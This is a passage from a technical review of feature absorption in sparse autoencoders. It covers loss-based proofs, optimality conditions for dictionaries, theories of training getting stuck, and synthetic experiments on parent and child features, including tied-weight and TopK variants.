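With λ = 0.1 and p₁₁ = 0.05, full absorption remains the best choice as long as p₀₁ is at most 0.0025, which means that at most about one in 21 of the child's appearances occurs without the parent. If p₀₁ is 0.01, or one appearance in six, the best δ is 0.25, and full absorption is worse than none. Without hierarchy, absorption within this family is only slight. For two independent features with the same overall rates as in the worked example, 25% and 5% of inputs, the best δ is below 0.02.

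Unit columns change these figures somewhat but not the conclusion about small δ. But the formula predicts much less absorption than one trained SAE showed. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on data where 5% of the child's appearances were without the parent. When both were present, the parent's latent fired at about two-thirds of its usual strength. Their penalty weight was 0.00003, for which the formula gives a best δ below 0.001. Most of the absorption in that SAE must have some other cause, possibly the path training took.

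### What the proof assumes

Absorption can still lower the loss if f₁ and f₂ overlap instead of meeting at a right angle. Suitable encoders can still separate the two directions, and with unit columns the diagonal is still shorter than the two sides combined, though the reduction is smaller. When the cosine between the directions is 0.5, the L1 penalty on a dog falls from 2 to 1.73, compared with 1.41 for a right angle. This matters because the evidence for right angles comes from the last layer of language models, and most SAEs train on earlier ones. But in superposition many other features also overlap with these two, and the proof excludes any interference from them.

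The assumption of equal magnitudes matters more. Suppose "animal" has strength a on some dogs while "dog" still has strength 1. The "dog" latent always adds δ of the parent direction, and the "animal" latent can supply the remaining a − δ if that isn't negative. Under full absorption (δ = 1), a dog with a = 1.2 is still reconstructed accurately because the "animal" latent fires at 0.2. With a = 0.8, the "dog" latent adds 0.2 too much, nothing can subtract the excess, and the squared error is 0.04. This error favors partial absorption when the training data includes both kinds of dog. The "animal" latent would then fire weakly on most dogs, as in the cases of partial absorption described earlier.

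Leaving out biases barely weakens the argument, because an SAE with biases can set them to zero and reach the same sequence of solutions, each with a lower loss than the last.

The proof considers only one family of weights. This is enough to show that the correct solution is not a minimum of the loss, because the family contains a downhill path away from it. An SAE that started with perfect "animal" and "dog" latents could lower its loss by making them less accurate. The proof doesn't try to show that full absorption is the best solution, which would require comparing it with every other choice of weights. Chanin and colleagues conclude that training will favour more absorption "assuming the SAE learns or is constrained to these forms" of encoder and decoder.

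No member of the family exactly minimizes an L1 loss. All of them reconstruct perfectly, but shrinking their activations slightly always lowers the loss, because it reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error.

### Combinations without a hierarchy

Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* makes a broader argument, which requires only that two features often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, not that they form a hierarchy.

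Till imagines an SAE with three latents and a model with three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and occur both separately and together, while feature 3 is rare. Instead of learning the preferred one latent per feature, the SAE could use one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the combination, leaving none for feature 3. Each input containing feature 1, feature 2 or both would then activate only one of these latents. The encoders for features 1 and 2 would need negative weights to keep their latents off when both features are present, which is the role of the −δf₂ term in the "animal" encoder.

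This lowers the loss only if feature 3 is rare enough. Take unit columns, λ = 0.1, perpendicular features of strength 1, and a combination that occurs on 5% of inputs. The combined latent lowers the L1 norm of the activations on each such input by 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which lowers the average loss by 0.0029. Each appearance of feature 3 now adds an error of 1 but removes a penalty of 0.1. The total loss therefore falls if feature 3 appears on fewer than about one input in 300. A language model presumably has many features rarer than this, and many pairs that occur together.

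The hierarchy in the proof means a combined latent needs no extra slot. Two features without a hierarchy produce three different inputs (each alone, and both together), so a latent for the combination has to take a slot from another feature. A parent and its child produce only two, the parent alone and both together, because the child never appears alone. The combined latent can therefore take the child's slot.

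Making the SAE wider might not give feature 3 a latent. Till argued that the extra latents might instead go to further combinations of features 1 and 2, in different proportions, if those are common enough. Lowering the penalty weight would weaken the incentive to combine features, but it would also weaken the pressure for sparse codes, which makes latents readable. Till doubted that any setting avoids both problems. This informal argument shows that solutions that combine features can have a lower loss, not that SAEs find them.

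Till proposed adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder columns. In the two-feature family, the cosine between the "animal" and "dog" columns is δ/√(1 + δ²), which rises from 0 to 0.71 as δ goes from 0 to 1. With unit columns, a penalty of μ times this cosine cancels the advantage of absorption once μ is at least λp₁₁, which is 0.005 in the running example. In the comments, a reader reported that a penalty of this kind lowered the reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0 in a quick trial on a one-layer model. The trial did not examine absorption. Till recognised that the penalty would also push apart any features whose true directions are similar.

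### The best dictionary for a nested pair

In the survey *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) poses a more general form of the question of other optima, for dictionaries with unit columns and an L1 penalty. The open problem is to determine when every optimal solution recovers the true directions and when it merges features that occur together. The classical theorems Levine describes guarantee the recovery of a dictionary when the combinations of active features are varied enough, but features in a network occur together too systematically for those theorems to apply.

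Plascencia reports that Levine's accompanying research agenda proves that, for a single parent and child, the best dictionary has one column along the parent and one along the joint direction, which is (f₁ + f₂)/√2 for features of equal strength. These are the decoder columns of the proof at δ = 1, rescaled to unit length. Full absorption is therefore the best solution for this pair among all dictionaries, not only among those in the family parameterized by δ.

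When the strengths are fixed, this follows from the path picture. Every reconstruction is a path made of straight stretches, and no path to a point is shorter than the straight line to it. A column that points directly at an input therefore gives that input the lowest possible sparsity penalty. There are only two non-zero inputs, f₁ and f₁ + f₂, so two columns are enough to reach the minimum for both, and adding more latents could not lower the penalty.

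Levine's result concerns "exact coding", in which each input gets the best possible activations for the dictionary. An SAE's encoder has to compute the activations in one step, and in general it may not find the best ones. For the nested pair it can, because the encoder directions f₁ − f₂ and f₂, suitably scaled, produce the optimal activations on both inputs, including the slight shrinkage due to the L1 penalty. So in the two-feature case, at least, using a real encoder instead of exact coding does not prevent absorption.

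### Does training reach that solution?

Gradient descent can leave the correct solution. Suppose that only the "animal" encoder changes at first, from f₁ to f₁ − δf₂, and both decoders stay fixed. On each dog, the "animal" latent then fires at 1 − δ, which reduces the penalty by λδ and adds δ² to the error. This lowers the loss for any δ smaller than λ. Whenever the "dog" latent is active, the output is now missing δf₁, so adding δf₁ to that latent's decoder column corrects the error. The encoder can then move a little further. If the decoder changed first, the output would contain too much f₁ and the loss would rise, so the process has to start with the L1 penalty changing the encoder.

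But real training starts from random weights, usually with thousands of latents and features, and may never come near the correct solution or the absorbed one. Plascencia warns that results about the best possible dictionary may not apply to trained SAEs, which differ from the two-feature case in their encoder, finite data, number of features and optimisation path. His experiments with 256 synthetic features give this warning some support, because they produced no merged pairs even though the SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly.

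## General theory: when a dictionary can hold both a parent and its child

The two-feature proof covers one parent and one child, and assumes the rest of the dictionary already works. A real dictionary has thousands of columns, and a parent such as "dog" has many children. An encoder could easily support one latent that fires on every dog and another that fires only on labradors. The main obstacle is that no dictionary with such a pair minimises the loss. The path that training takes may also be an obstacle.

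### What an encoder can represent

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of activations to which it applies. (The Zhang of *HiPACE* is a different researcher.) A latent also defines a set, the activations on which it fires. With ReLU, this set is all activations on one side of a flat boundary.

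The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every line segment between any two points in the region. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single latent can pick out a concept if and only if the hull of the concept's activations and the hull of all other activations share no points, even at their edges. Let f₁ be the direction of "dog" and f₂ the direction of "labrador". The possible activations are 0 for no dog, f₁ for dogs that are not labradors, and f₁ + f₂ for labradors. The hull for all dogs is the line segment from f₁ to f₁ + f₂, which does not contain 0. The hull for labradors is the single point f₁ + f₂, which is not on the segment from 0 to f₁ that forms the hull of the other activations. So one latent can cover all dogs while another covers only labradors. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

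In this framework, absorption is the part of the child concept on which the parent's latent does not fire. If C is the set of labradors and θ is the set of inputs on which the "dog" latent fires, absorption occurs when C ∖ θ, the labradors on which it does not fire, has probability above zero. If labradors make up 5% of inputs and the latent fires on none of them, that probability is 0.05. Like the first measurements of absorption, this definition does not capture partial absorption.

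The definition also counts misses that have nothing to do with the child's latent, such as those of a "dog" latent that is simply unreliable. Across 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that the absorption rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the rate of all misses, but 0.95 with the rate of misses on which another latent took over. A usable definition must therefore also require that another latent takes over when the parent's latent misses.

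### A condition on optimal dictionaries

Dorrell studies which dictionaries with columns of length 1 can minimise a loss with an L1 penalty. Like Levine's result, the analysis assumes exact coding instead of a real encoder. Trained SAEs can miss the optimum it describes, as Plascencia's did.

The condition uses each latent's normalised activity, which is its activation divided by its average activation over all inputs, minus 1. It is −1 when the latent is off and averages zero over the data. For example, a "labrador" latent that fires at strength 1 on 5% of inputs has an average activation of 0.05, so its normalised activity is 19 on those inputs and −1 on all others.

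Now take any latent d and list the cosines between its decoder column and the other columns. In an optimal dictionary,

(−cos θ₁, −cos θ₂, …) ∈ the convex hull of the other latents' normalised activities on inputs where d is off

If there is only one other latent, the hull is the interval from the lowest to the highest value of that latent's normalised activity while d is off.

Suppose that d is "dog", the other latent is "French", and the two concepts are independent. Text without dogs is sometimes French and sometimes not. If French text is fairly rare, the interval runs from −1 to well above 1, so it contains the negated cosine whatever the angle between the columns. But "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so its normalised activity is then always −1 and the interval shrinks to that one point. The condition then holds only if the cosine is 1, which would make the two columns identical.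 An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "dog" latent that fires on every dog and a separate "labrador" latent.

The instability comes from the same step as in the two-feature proof. This step lowers the "dog" activation on each labrador by a small amount ε and adds ε times the "dog" column to the "labrador" column. For unit columns at an angle θ, this reduces the L1 penalty on each labrador by about ε(1 − cos θ), which is positive unless the columns are identical. Dorrell's condition on the cosines does not contain λ.

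If the "labrador" latent sometimes fires while "dog" is off, the same change would push the "dog" activation below zero on those inputs. Dorrell's calculation avoids this by raising the "dog" activation slightly on every input. The decoder's bias can cancel the effect on the output, but the L1 penalty increases. The pair then passes if the highest "labrador" activation without "dog" is at least (1 − cos θ) times the average "labrador" activation. For perpendicular columns and the frequencies above, it would be enough for "labrador" to fire without "dog" on one input, at 5% of its usual strength.

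### How splitting and absorption restore stability

Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with latents for labradors, poodles, terriers and so on. No two of them fire together, and while "labrador" is off, "poodle" is sometimes on and sometimes off. Dorrell proves that such mutually exclusive latents meet the condition if, for every latent k,

Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over the other latents, qⱼ is how often latent j fires, and on some inputs none of them fires. The frequencies add up to less than 1, so the inequality always holds when no cosine is negative. Breeds that share a "dog" component should have positive cosines, which makes it even easier to satisfy.

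Absorption keeps a "dog" latent but turns it off on labradors. This makes "dog" one more exclusive category, which is why Dorrell counts absorption as a kind of splitting. In the two-feature example, full absorption gives the columns a cosine of 0.71. While "dog" is off, the normalised activity of "labrador" is either −1 or 19. The interval between these values contains −0.71, so the condition holds in this direction. It also holds in the other direction if other dogs make up 20% of inputs, because the normalised activity of "dog" while "labrador" is off is then either −1 or 4.

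If every labrador contains "dog" at the same strength, only full absorption passes. At δ = 0.5, for example, the "dog" latent still fires on every labrador, so the "labrador" latent never fires without it, and the cosine of 0.45 is far below 1. If the strength varies, the "dog" latent may be off on some labradors and fire faintly on others, and partial absorption can then pass too.

The "dog" latent is still distorted if the dictionary leaves out "labrador". Dorrell derives a similar condition for features that have no latent, and this condition forces the "dog" column to include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model. This matches the description of feature hedging.

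### Why wider dictionaries keep splitting

An input's L1 penalty is lowest when a decoder column points straight at it, as the path picture showed for a parent and child. Dorrell extends this to whole datasets. With enough spare latents, the best dictionary activates at most one latent per input. Each latent then encodes all the inputs on one ray, a straight line outward from the decoder's bias. The smallest dictionary that achieves the minimum loss has one latent for each ray that contains inputs, not counting inputs so close to the bias that encoding them would add more L1 penalty than it would remove in reconstruction error.

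There can be far more rays than features. For example, 70 latents could describe every combination of 20 breeds and 50 unrelated settings, such as a park or a kennel. But the combinations lie on 1,000 rays, so widening the dictionary could keep lowering the loss until it had 1,000 latents.

Dorrell also derives a test for when splitting stops. With the penalty written as 2λ‖z‖₁, a new latent can lower the loss as long as some input has a reconstruction error longer than λ. The penalty makes two perpendicular active latents each fall short by λ, which leaves an error of 1.41λ, so a combined latent would help. A solution that passes this test and meets the other local conditions is the best possible one. Real dictionaries are far too narrow for Dorrell's proof that every local minimum is global, which requires N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activations, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ for the 8 billion activations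 in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on web text at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In a sample of 65,024 tokens from the same kind of text, about 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition, and neither did any of the larger sets of up to 100 latents that Dorrell tried. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% gave 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again with no violations.

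Violations appeared when the SAE processed activations unlike those it was trained on. There were 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and three at layer 10. There were also violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but none on English Wikipedia. For example, one latent responds to foreign words inside English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires on so many tokens that a grammatical latent for words like "as" never fires without it, although the two almost never fired together on the training text.

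The result agrees with the theory, but the test is easy to pass, because a single token on which the child's latent fires without the parent's can be enough. In the earlier two-feature calculation with λ = 0.1, full absorption was the best choice even when one in 21 of the child's appearances lacked the parent. A pair can therefore meet this necessary condition for an optimum even though absorption would lower the loss. The test probably also missed many of the latents most likely to absorb, since a latent for one word such as "short" would normally fire on far fewer than 0.2% of tokens. The violations on other text show that pairs can fail, but they come from latents that begin to fire almost everywhere on unfamiliar input, which is different from a hierarchy like "dog" and "labrador".

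The Gemma-2-2B study by Zhang and colleagues covers narrower latents, on tokens sorted by first letter. Of the latents that took over tokens a first-letter latent had missed, 99.99% had sets that did not lie inside the first-letter latent's set. In one SAE with an L0 of 40, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens beginning with "s". Another latent, for the fragment "st", fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding". We would expect this lack of nesting from Dorrell's theory. But about half the tokens on which the absorbing latents fired did not begin with the relevant letter, so many of these latents are not children of the first-letter concept in the strict sense.

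Nesting became more common as L0 rose. The probability that the parent's latent fires when the child's does went from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. SAEs with many active latents can therefore hold pairs that are close to nested, and the few cases where the child's latent fires without the parent's may be enough for such pairs to pass Dorrell's condition. In the TopK SAEs, the parent's latent usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but too many other latents scored higher. This fits the earlier argument that a TopK SAE drops a weakened parent latent when it runs out of slots.

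### Solutions where training might stall

Absorption might also occur because training gets stuck before it reaches the best solution. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, develop this explanation for SAEs and related methods. Their loss contains only the reconstruction error, and sparsity comes from the activation function, such as ReLU or TopK. They approximate this loss by a sum in which each feature appears alone:

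L ≈ Σ M_d ‖f_d − W_dec σ(W_enc f_d)‖²

Here f_d is the direction of feature d, and M_d is larger for features that often appear alone and at high strength.

A solution is a partial minimum of this loss if changing only the decoder can't lower the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder while each latent still fires on the same features. Tang and colleagues give an example with two latents and two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first latent has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), and the second latent never fires. Both features activate the first latent at strength 1 and produce the output (½, ½). Each has a squared error of ½, so the total loss is 1 if both features have weight 1, whereas one latent per feature would bring it to 0. The solution is still a partial minimum, because (½, ½) is the best decoder direction for this encoder and (1, 1) is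 the best encoder direction for this decoder.

They then prove that such points are common. An assignment of features to latents is "realisable" if some encoder produces it when each feature appears alone. If any realisable assignment gives each feature exactly one latent and gives at least one latent several features, it has a partial minimum with a loss above zero.

Their theorem on absorption applies to hierarchies. Suppose a "dog" latent fires on border collies, golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. If that assignment is realisable, so is another in which one breed has its own latent and the "dog" latent fires only on the other three. Tang and colleagues prove this by picking the breed that activates the "dog" latent most weakly. If the responses are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, a firing threshold of 0.7 excludes only the first breed, and a new encoder row along that breed's own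 direction can detect it. The proof requires a threshold or a bias, because scaling down the encoder row of a plain ReLU latent never turns it off.

The theorem does not show why training would prefer the assignment with a gap, because by the same theorem the assignment in which "dog" covers all four breeds also has a partial minimum. "Realisable" means only that suitable encoder weights exist. Both gradients vanish at a partial minimum, but changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the loss, so gradient descent need not get stuck there. The loss also has no sparsity penalty, whereas in the two-feature proof the reduction in this penalty drives absorption.

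The theorem's treatment of hierarchy is also a problem, because the parent is just the set of its children, with no direction of its own. If a parent did have a direction, it would be active whenever one of its children was, and a loss that considers each feature alone would leave out those inputs, which are the ones on which absorption occurs. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their results rely on extreme sparsity and independent features. This approximate loss differs from the true loss by at most n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of features, C is the largest squared error on any input, and 1 − S is the highest probability that a feature is active. The theorem permits probabilities up to 1/n. At that limit, inputs contain at most one active feature on average, and the bound is uninformative because it equals C, the largest error possible.

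Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring to help SAEs avoid the many wrong solutions. It adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards known directions. On artificial data with 1,000 features and no hierarchy, anchoring raised a BatchTopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features from 84.8% to 89.4%.

### When one parent latent replaces the children

Zhang uses "absorption" to mean the collapse of a family such as "fruit" into one latent, but "parent-only coding" is a clearer name for this. *HiPACE* contains a formula for when parent-only coding is more efficient than having a latent for each child.

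Let v be the parent's direction, and give each child the direction v + αrᵢ. The vectors v and rᵢ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and α sets how distinct the children are. If k children are present at once, the activation is

x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. With one latent per child, the SAE reconstructs x exactly at a cost of λk. With a single latent along v, firing at strength k, it misses all the rᵢ terms. The error is α²k, and the total cost is α²k + λ. Parent-only coding is therefore at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, which rearranges to

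λ ≥ λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

For three active children and α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375.

| λ | Three child latents | One parent latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.900 | 1.050 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.500 | 1.500 | 1.250 |

If only one child is present, using the parent latent gives a loss of α² + λ and using the child latent gives a loss of λ, so parent-only coding never gives the lower loss. This limits how often the formula applies to language, because a token that means "apple" does not usually also mean "banana". As k increases, the threshold falls towards α².

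In this model, the alternative to parent-only coding is absorption in the usual sense, because there is no parent latent and each child's latent writes v + αrᵢ, which includes the parent's direction. A result that Zhang would describe as less absorption can therefore mean that more child latents have absorbed their parent. A clean dictionary, with one latent for v and one for each rᵢ, would also reconstruct x exactly, but it needs k + 1 active latents, so its loss is always λ higher than with the child latents alone.

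The formula compares only dictionaries that have either a latent along v or the child latents, so it does not rule out a dictionary with both. With α² = 0.25 and λ = 0.4, the child latents give a lower loss when one or two children are active, and the parent latent does when three or more are. A dictionary wide enough for both could use whichever gives the lower loss for each input. But its parent latent would be inactive whenever only one or two children were present, so it would still be a poor detector of fruit.

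Zhang compared the threshold with simulated data for 30 combinations of family size and α². In every case, the penalty at which parent-only coding had the lower loss on half the inputs was within 6% of the prediction. This check computes the same two losses that define the threshold, so it mainly confirms that a typical value of k can replace the varying number of active children. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's residuals.

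The evidence from a real language model is harder to interpret. Zhang preregistered a test on 50 WordNet families in Pythia-160m, using the size of each family in place of k. In theory, families with a lower threshold should collapse more, meaning that more of their words share the same strongest latent. Zhang predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and collapse but found +0.41. Zhang attributes much of this result to the measure, which gives small families higher scores by chance. Another diagnostic, which did not involve family size, also went against the theory.

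Zhang then developed a different statistic, which measures how much better the decoder columns match a family's shared direction than the directions of its members. With family size held constant, its correlation with the threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. Zhang settled on the method before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91, and random groups of words did not show the same correlations. The relationship seems real, at least in this model. But for families of equal size the threshold depends only on α², so the correlations show that the spread of a family's members is related to the dictionary's structure. They don't show that the dictionary switches at λ_c, and the TopK SAEs in this test had no λ to compare with λ_c.

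### Where the predictions differ

The theories conflict on the effect of the penalty and on the clean solution, in which the parent and child each have a latent for their own direction.

| Theory | Clean parent and child latents | Effect of a larger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dorrell | Never optimal | Larger saving from absorption, but the clean pair is unstable at any positive penalty |
| Tang and colleagues | One latent per feature gives zero error if directions are perpendicular, but training may miss it | None, since the loss has no penalty |
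| Zhang | Always cost more than child latents that include the parent | A switch from child latents to a single parent latent |

Reconstruction error could help tell the explanations apart. In Dorrell's account, absorption reduces activation without making the reconstruction worse. In Tang and colleagues' account, the SAE has stopped at a solution with avoidable error, and restarting its unused latents could help it leave that solution.

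A more direct test is to start training an SAE from the clean solution. If absorption occurs only because training gets stuck, the SAE should keep that solution, because its reconstruction is already correct. If Dorrell's account applies to real encoders, the parent's latent should begin to activate less strongly when the child is present. This test requires knowing the data's true features, which is possible for artificial activations but not yet for a language model's.

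## Small synthetic experiments: absorption on demand

Researchers who create artificial activations choose the features themselves, so they know what a correct SAE would look like and can change one property of the data at a time. Chanin and colleagues used such activations in *A is for Absorption* to switch absorption on and off.

### Four features, with and without a hierarchy

Their artificial model has four features, each a random direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, all at right angles. One feature appears on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and an input is the sum of the directions present. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million such inputs, using an L1 coefficient of 0.00003, and compared each latent's encoder and decoder directions with the four true features.

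When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. Each decoder direction matched one feature, and each encoder separated that feature from the rest.

The researchers then made one of the rare features depend on the common one, so that it appeared only when the common feature was present. This turned the two into a child and a parent. The child still appeared on 5% of inputs, and the other two features stayed independent. The new SAE learned these latents:

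| Latent | Fires on | Adds to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | Parent without child | Parent |
| Child's | Child | Parent + child |
| Third and fourth | One independent feature each | The same feature |

The parent's encoder had gained a negative child component, and the child's decoder had gained the parent's direction. This matches the idealised "starts with S" and "short" pair from earlier, but here the solution was learned in training. In one run of this set-up, when both features were present, the parent's latent stayed at zero and the child's latent fired at 1.42, almost √2, which is the length of the diagonal in the path picture.

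The frequencies, number of latents and penalty were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from which features appear together. The SAE still learned the two independent features perfectly, so poor overall training does not explain the result.

The dependence makes the two features correlated, and it also removes every input on which the child appears alone. An experiment in *Feature Hedging* tests correlation without the second change. Chanin and colleagues made one feature twice as likely when another was present (20% against 10%), and 60% of its appearances were still without the other. An SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly, and did so again when they reversed the percentages. A moderate correlation is therefore not enough to cause absorption in this setting.

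Bussmann and colleagues built their own artificial hierarchy of features and also found that, in a standard SAE with one latent per feature, parent latents stopped firing when a child feature was present.

Independent features are safe from absorption only if the SAE has no spare latents. In *Broken Latents*, a later blog post from the team that discovered absorption, an SAE with eight latents was trained on four independent features. Two latents died and one duplicated another, but one represented a combination of two features. When both features were present, only the combined latent fired. Demian Till's argument about combinations predicts this.

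### Starting from the correct solution

An SAE that starts with random weights might end up with absorption because it never finds the correct solution. *Feature Hedging* includes the test proposed at the end of the previous section, in which the SAE starts at the correct solution. Chanin and colleagues used a parent feature present in 25% of inputs and three child features, each present in 15% of the inputs that contain the parent. After training on 100 million samples, a standard SAE had moved away from the correct solution, and the parent's encoder had gained negative components of all three children.

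The sparsity penalty can explain this result, even though the children in this data sometimes appear together. Suppose each child's latent carries an amount δ of the parent's direction. With n children present, the reconstruction stays exact if the parent's latent fires at 1 − nδ, which is possible as long as nδ is at most 1. With three children, δ can therefore rise from 0 to 1/3, and the L1 penalty keeps falling as it does. Training can still get stuck in larger SAEs, but absorption doesn't depend on that, since this SAE began with nearly perfect reconstruction and still changed.

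### Why a parent's latent sometimes fires weakly

In the main experiment every feature had a fixed strength, which is unlikely in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1. The parent's latent then often fired alongside the child's, but weakly. In the table below, the first four columns are their measurements, and the last is a calculation that assumes decoder columns of length 1.

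| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Parent direction added by child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.78 |

The weak firing of the parent's latent corrects for the fixed ratio in which the child's latent adds parent and child. When the child's latent fires at 1.27, it adds 1.00 of the child and √(1.27² − 1) = 0.78 of the parent. This leaves 0.22 of the parent to add when the parent is at full strength and 0.12 when it is at 0.90, which are the values at which the parent's latent fired. When the parent is at 0.75, the child's latent already adds slightly too much of it, so the parent's latent stays off.

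Even with this correction, the two activations on the second row add up to only 1.49, compared with 2 for a correct SAE.

This is a problem for anyone using the parent's latent as a detector. When the child is present, a small drop in the parent's strength, from 0.90 to 0.75, stops the latent from firing, although the parent is clearly present at both strengths. Without the child, a parent at 0.75 should produce a strong activation.

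### A child that sometimes appears alone

In another variant, the parent was present for 95% of the child's appearances, and all strengths were fixed at 1.

| Parent | Child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

A child's latent that fires at 1.05 adds about 0.32 of the parent, and the parent's latent supplies nearly all of the rest. When the child appears alone, the SAE wrongly adds some of the parent, which gives a squared error of about 0.09. Absorption in this case damages the reconstruction, but only on a small share of inputs.

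These experiments suggest that absorption depends on how rarely the child appears without its parent. The SAEs learned both features correctly when the parent was present for 25% of the child's appearances (the independent case) and for 40% (the correlated case). On inputs containing both features, the parent's latent lost a third of its strength at 95% and did not fire at 100%. None of these experiments covered the range between 40% and 95%, where many related concepts in language probably lie.

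Absorption also depends on the strength of the penalty. In earlier runs of the 95% experiment, the parent's latent fired at 0.61 on joint inputs with an L1 coefficient of 0.005, and not at all with a coefficient of 0.02. This is good evidence that sparsity drives the effect, but it raises a doubt about which coefficient the SAE in the table above used. If it was the main experiment's 0.00003, a penalty more than 150 times smaller produced almost the same result as 0.005. The published run may have used a larger coefficient. Even 0.005 would not fully explain the gap noted earlier, because the two-feature formula then gives a best δ of only about 0.05.

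### Absorption without an L1 penalty

Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents and has no L1 penalty. They used 12 features because, with only four, even a small limit is large relative to the SAE. The parent appeared on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those. The other ten features each appeared independently on 15% of inputs. The parent's and child's latents showed a clear absorption pattern.

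The SAE in this experiment was limited to an average of two active latents per input. (One caption gives 12, but that would be no limit if the SAE has 12 latents, as in the team's other experiments.) An average input contains 10 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the limit. Full absorption saves one latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child, so the SAE needs only 1.90 active latents on average and can represent everything within its limit. This matches the earlier argument that absorption helps a TopK SAE when it runs out of slots.

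Repeating this experiment with a limit of three would be useful, because a correct SAE would then have more slots than it needs. Too low a limit can make an SAE mix correlated features in other ways, so a single run with a limit of two can't show how much absorption a BatchTopK SAE would have with a higher limit.

### The asymmetry between encoder and decoder

In all of these pairs, as in the first experiment, absorption distorts only the parent's encoder and the child's decoder. Feature hedging instead adds a positive amount of the child to both the encoder and the decoder of the parent's latent. To measure hedging in language-model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues look only at changes in existing latents' decoders, since absorption by a new child latent should leave the parent's decoder unchanged.

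The asymmetry could also help find absorption without labelled data. One could search for pairs of latents in which the first latent's encoder points away from the second's feature, while the second latent's decoder points partly towards the first. Chanin and colleagues suggest this search, and also suggest using absorption to discover which features form hierarchies, but they caution that an encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons.

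Interference can also make a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. Bricken and colleagues saw this difference in their own SAEs and thought it was useful because it helps the encoder tell similar features apart. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work, found a median cosine of 0.5 between a latent's two directions, which is lower than the 0.71 that full absorption of a single child gives the parent's latent. A gap between the two directions is therefore normal in a trained SAE, and only the specific pattern across a pair of latents would point to absorption.

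### Tied weights

If absorption needs different encoder and decoder directions, making them the same should prevent it. A tied SAE does this by using one direction per latent both to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. *Broken Latents* reports that tying the weights removed absorption in the four-feature model. Tying also worked when the SAE had more latents than there were features. For example, with eight latents, the tied SAE learned the four features and the other latents died.

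If an "animal" latent has no bias and fires on horses but not on dogs, its encoder needs at least as much negative "dog" as positive "animal". A tied latent would use the same direction for its output, so it would add a negative amount of "dog" to the reconstruction of every horse, and another latent would have to fire to cancel it.

That cancellation is possible, but it has a price. Suppose a tied SAE starts with perpendicular "animal" and "dog" directions and rotates them together by an angle θ:

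"animal" latent = cos θ · animal − sin θ · dog

"dog" latent = sin θ · animal + cos θ · dog

For angles up to 45°, the reconstruction stays exact. The L1 penalty for a dog falls from 2 to 2 cos θ, but the penalty for any other animal rises from 1 to cos θ + sin θ because both latents fire on it. If 5% of inputs are dogs and 20% are other animals, the expected penalty is 0.30 at 0° and 0.35 at 45°, so the correct solution, at 0°, has the lower penalty.

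The result changes if dogs are common. With 12.5% dogs and 12.5% other animals, the correct solution has a loss of 0.375 and the 45° rotation has a loss of 0.354. At that angle the "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs, so absorption would lower the loss even with tied weights. The rotation has the lower loss once the child accounts for more than about 41% of the parent's appearances. In the four-feature model the child accounts for 20%, well below this threshold. Even above the threshold, a small rotation away from the correct solution raises the loss, so training might stay there.

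*Broken Latents* gives a more general explanation, which is that tied SAEs can reduce interference between latents only by making their directions perpendicular. The true features in the main experiment are perpendicular, so a bias towards perpendicular directions helps the SAE find them. This bias may not help in a language model, where the evidence that features are perpendicular comes from the final layer and uses special coordinates.

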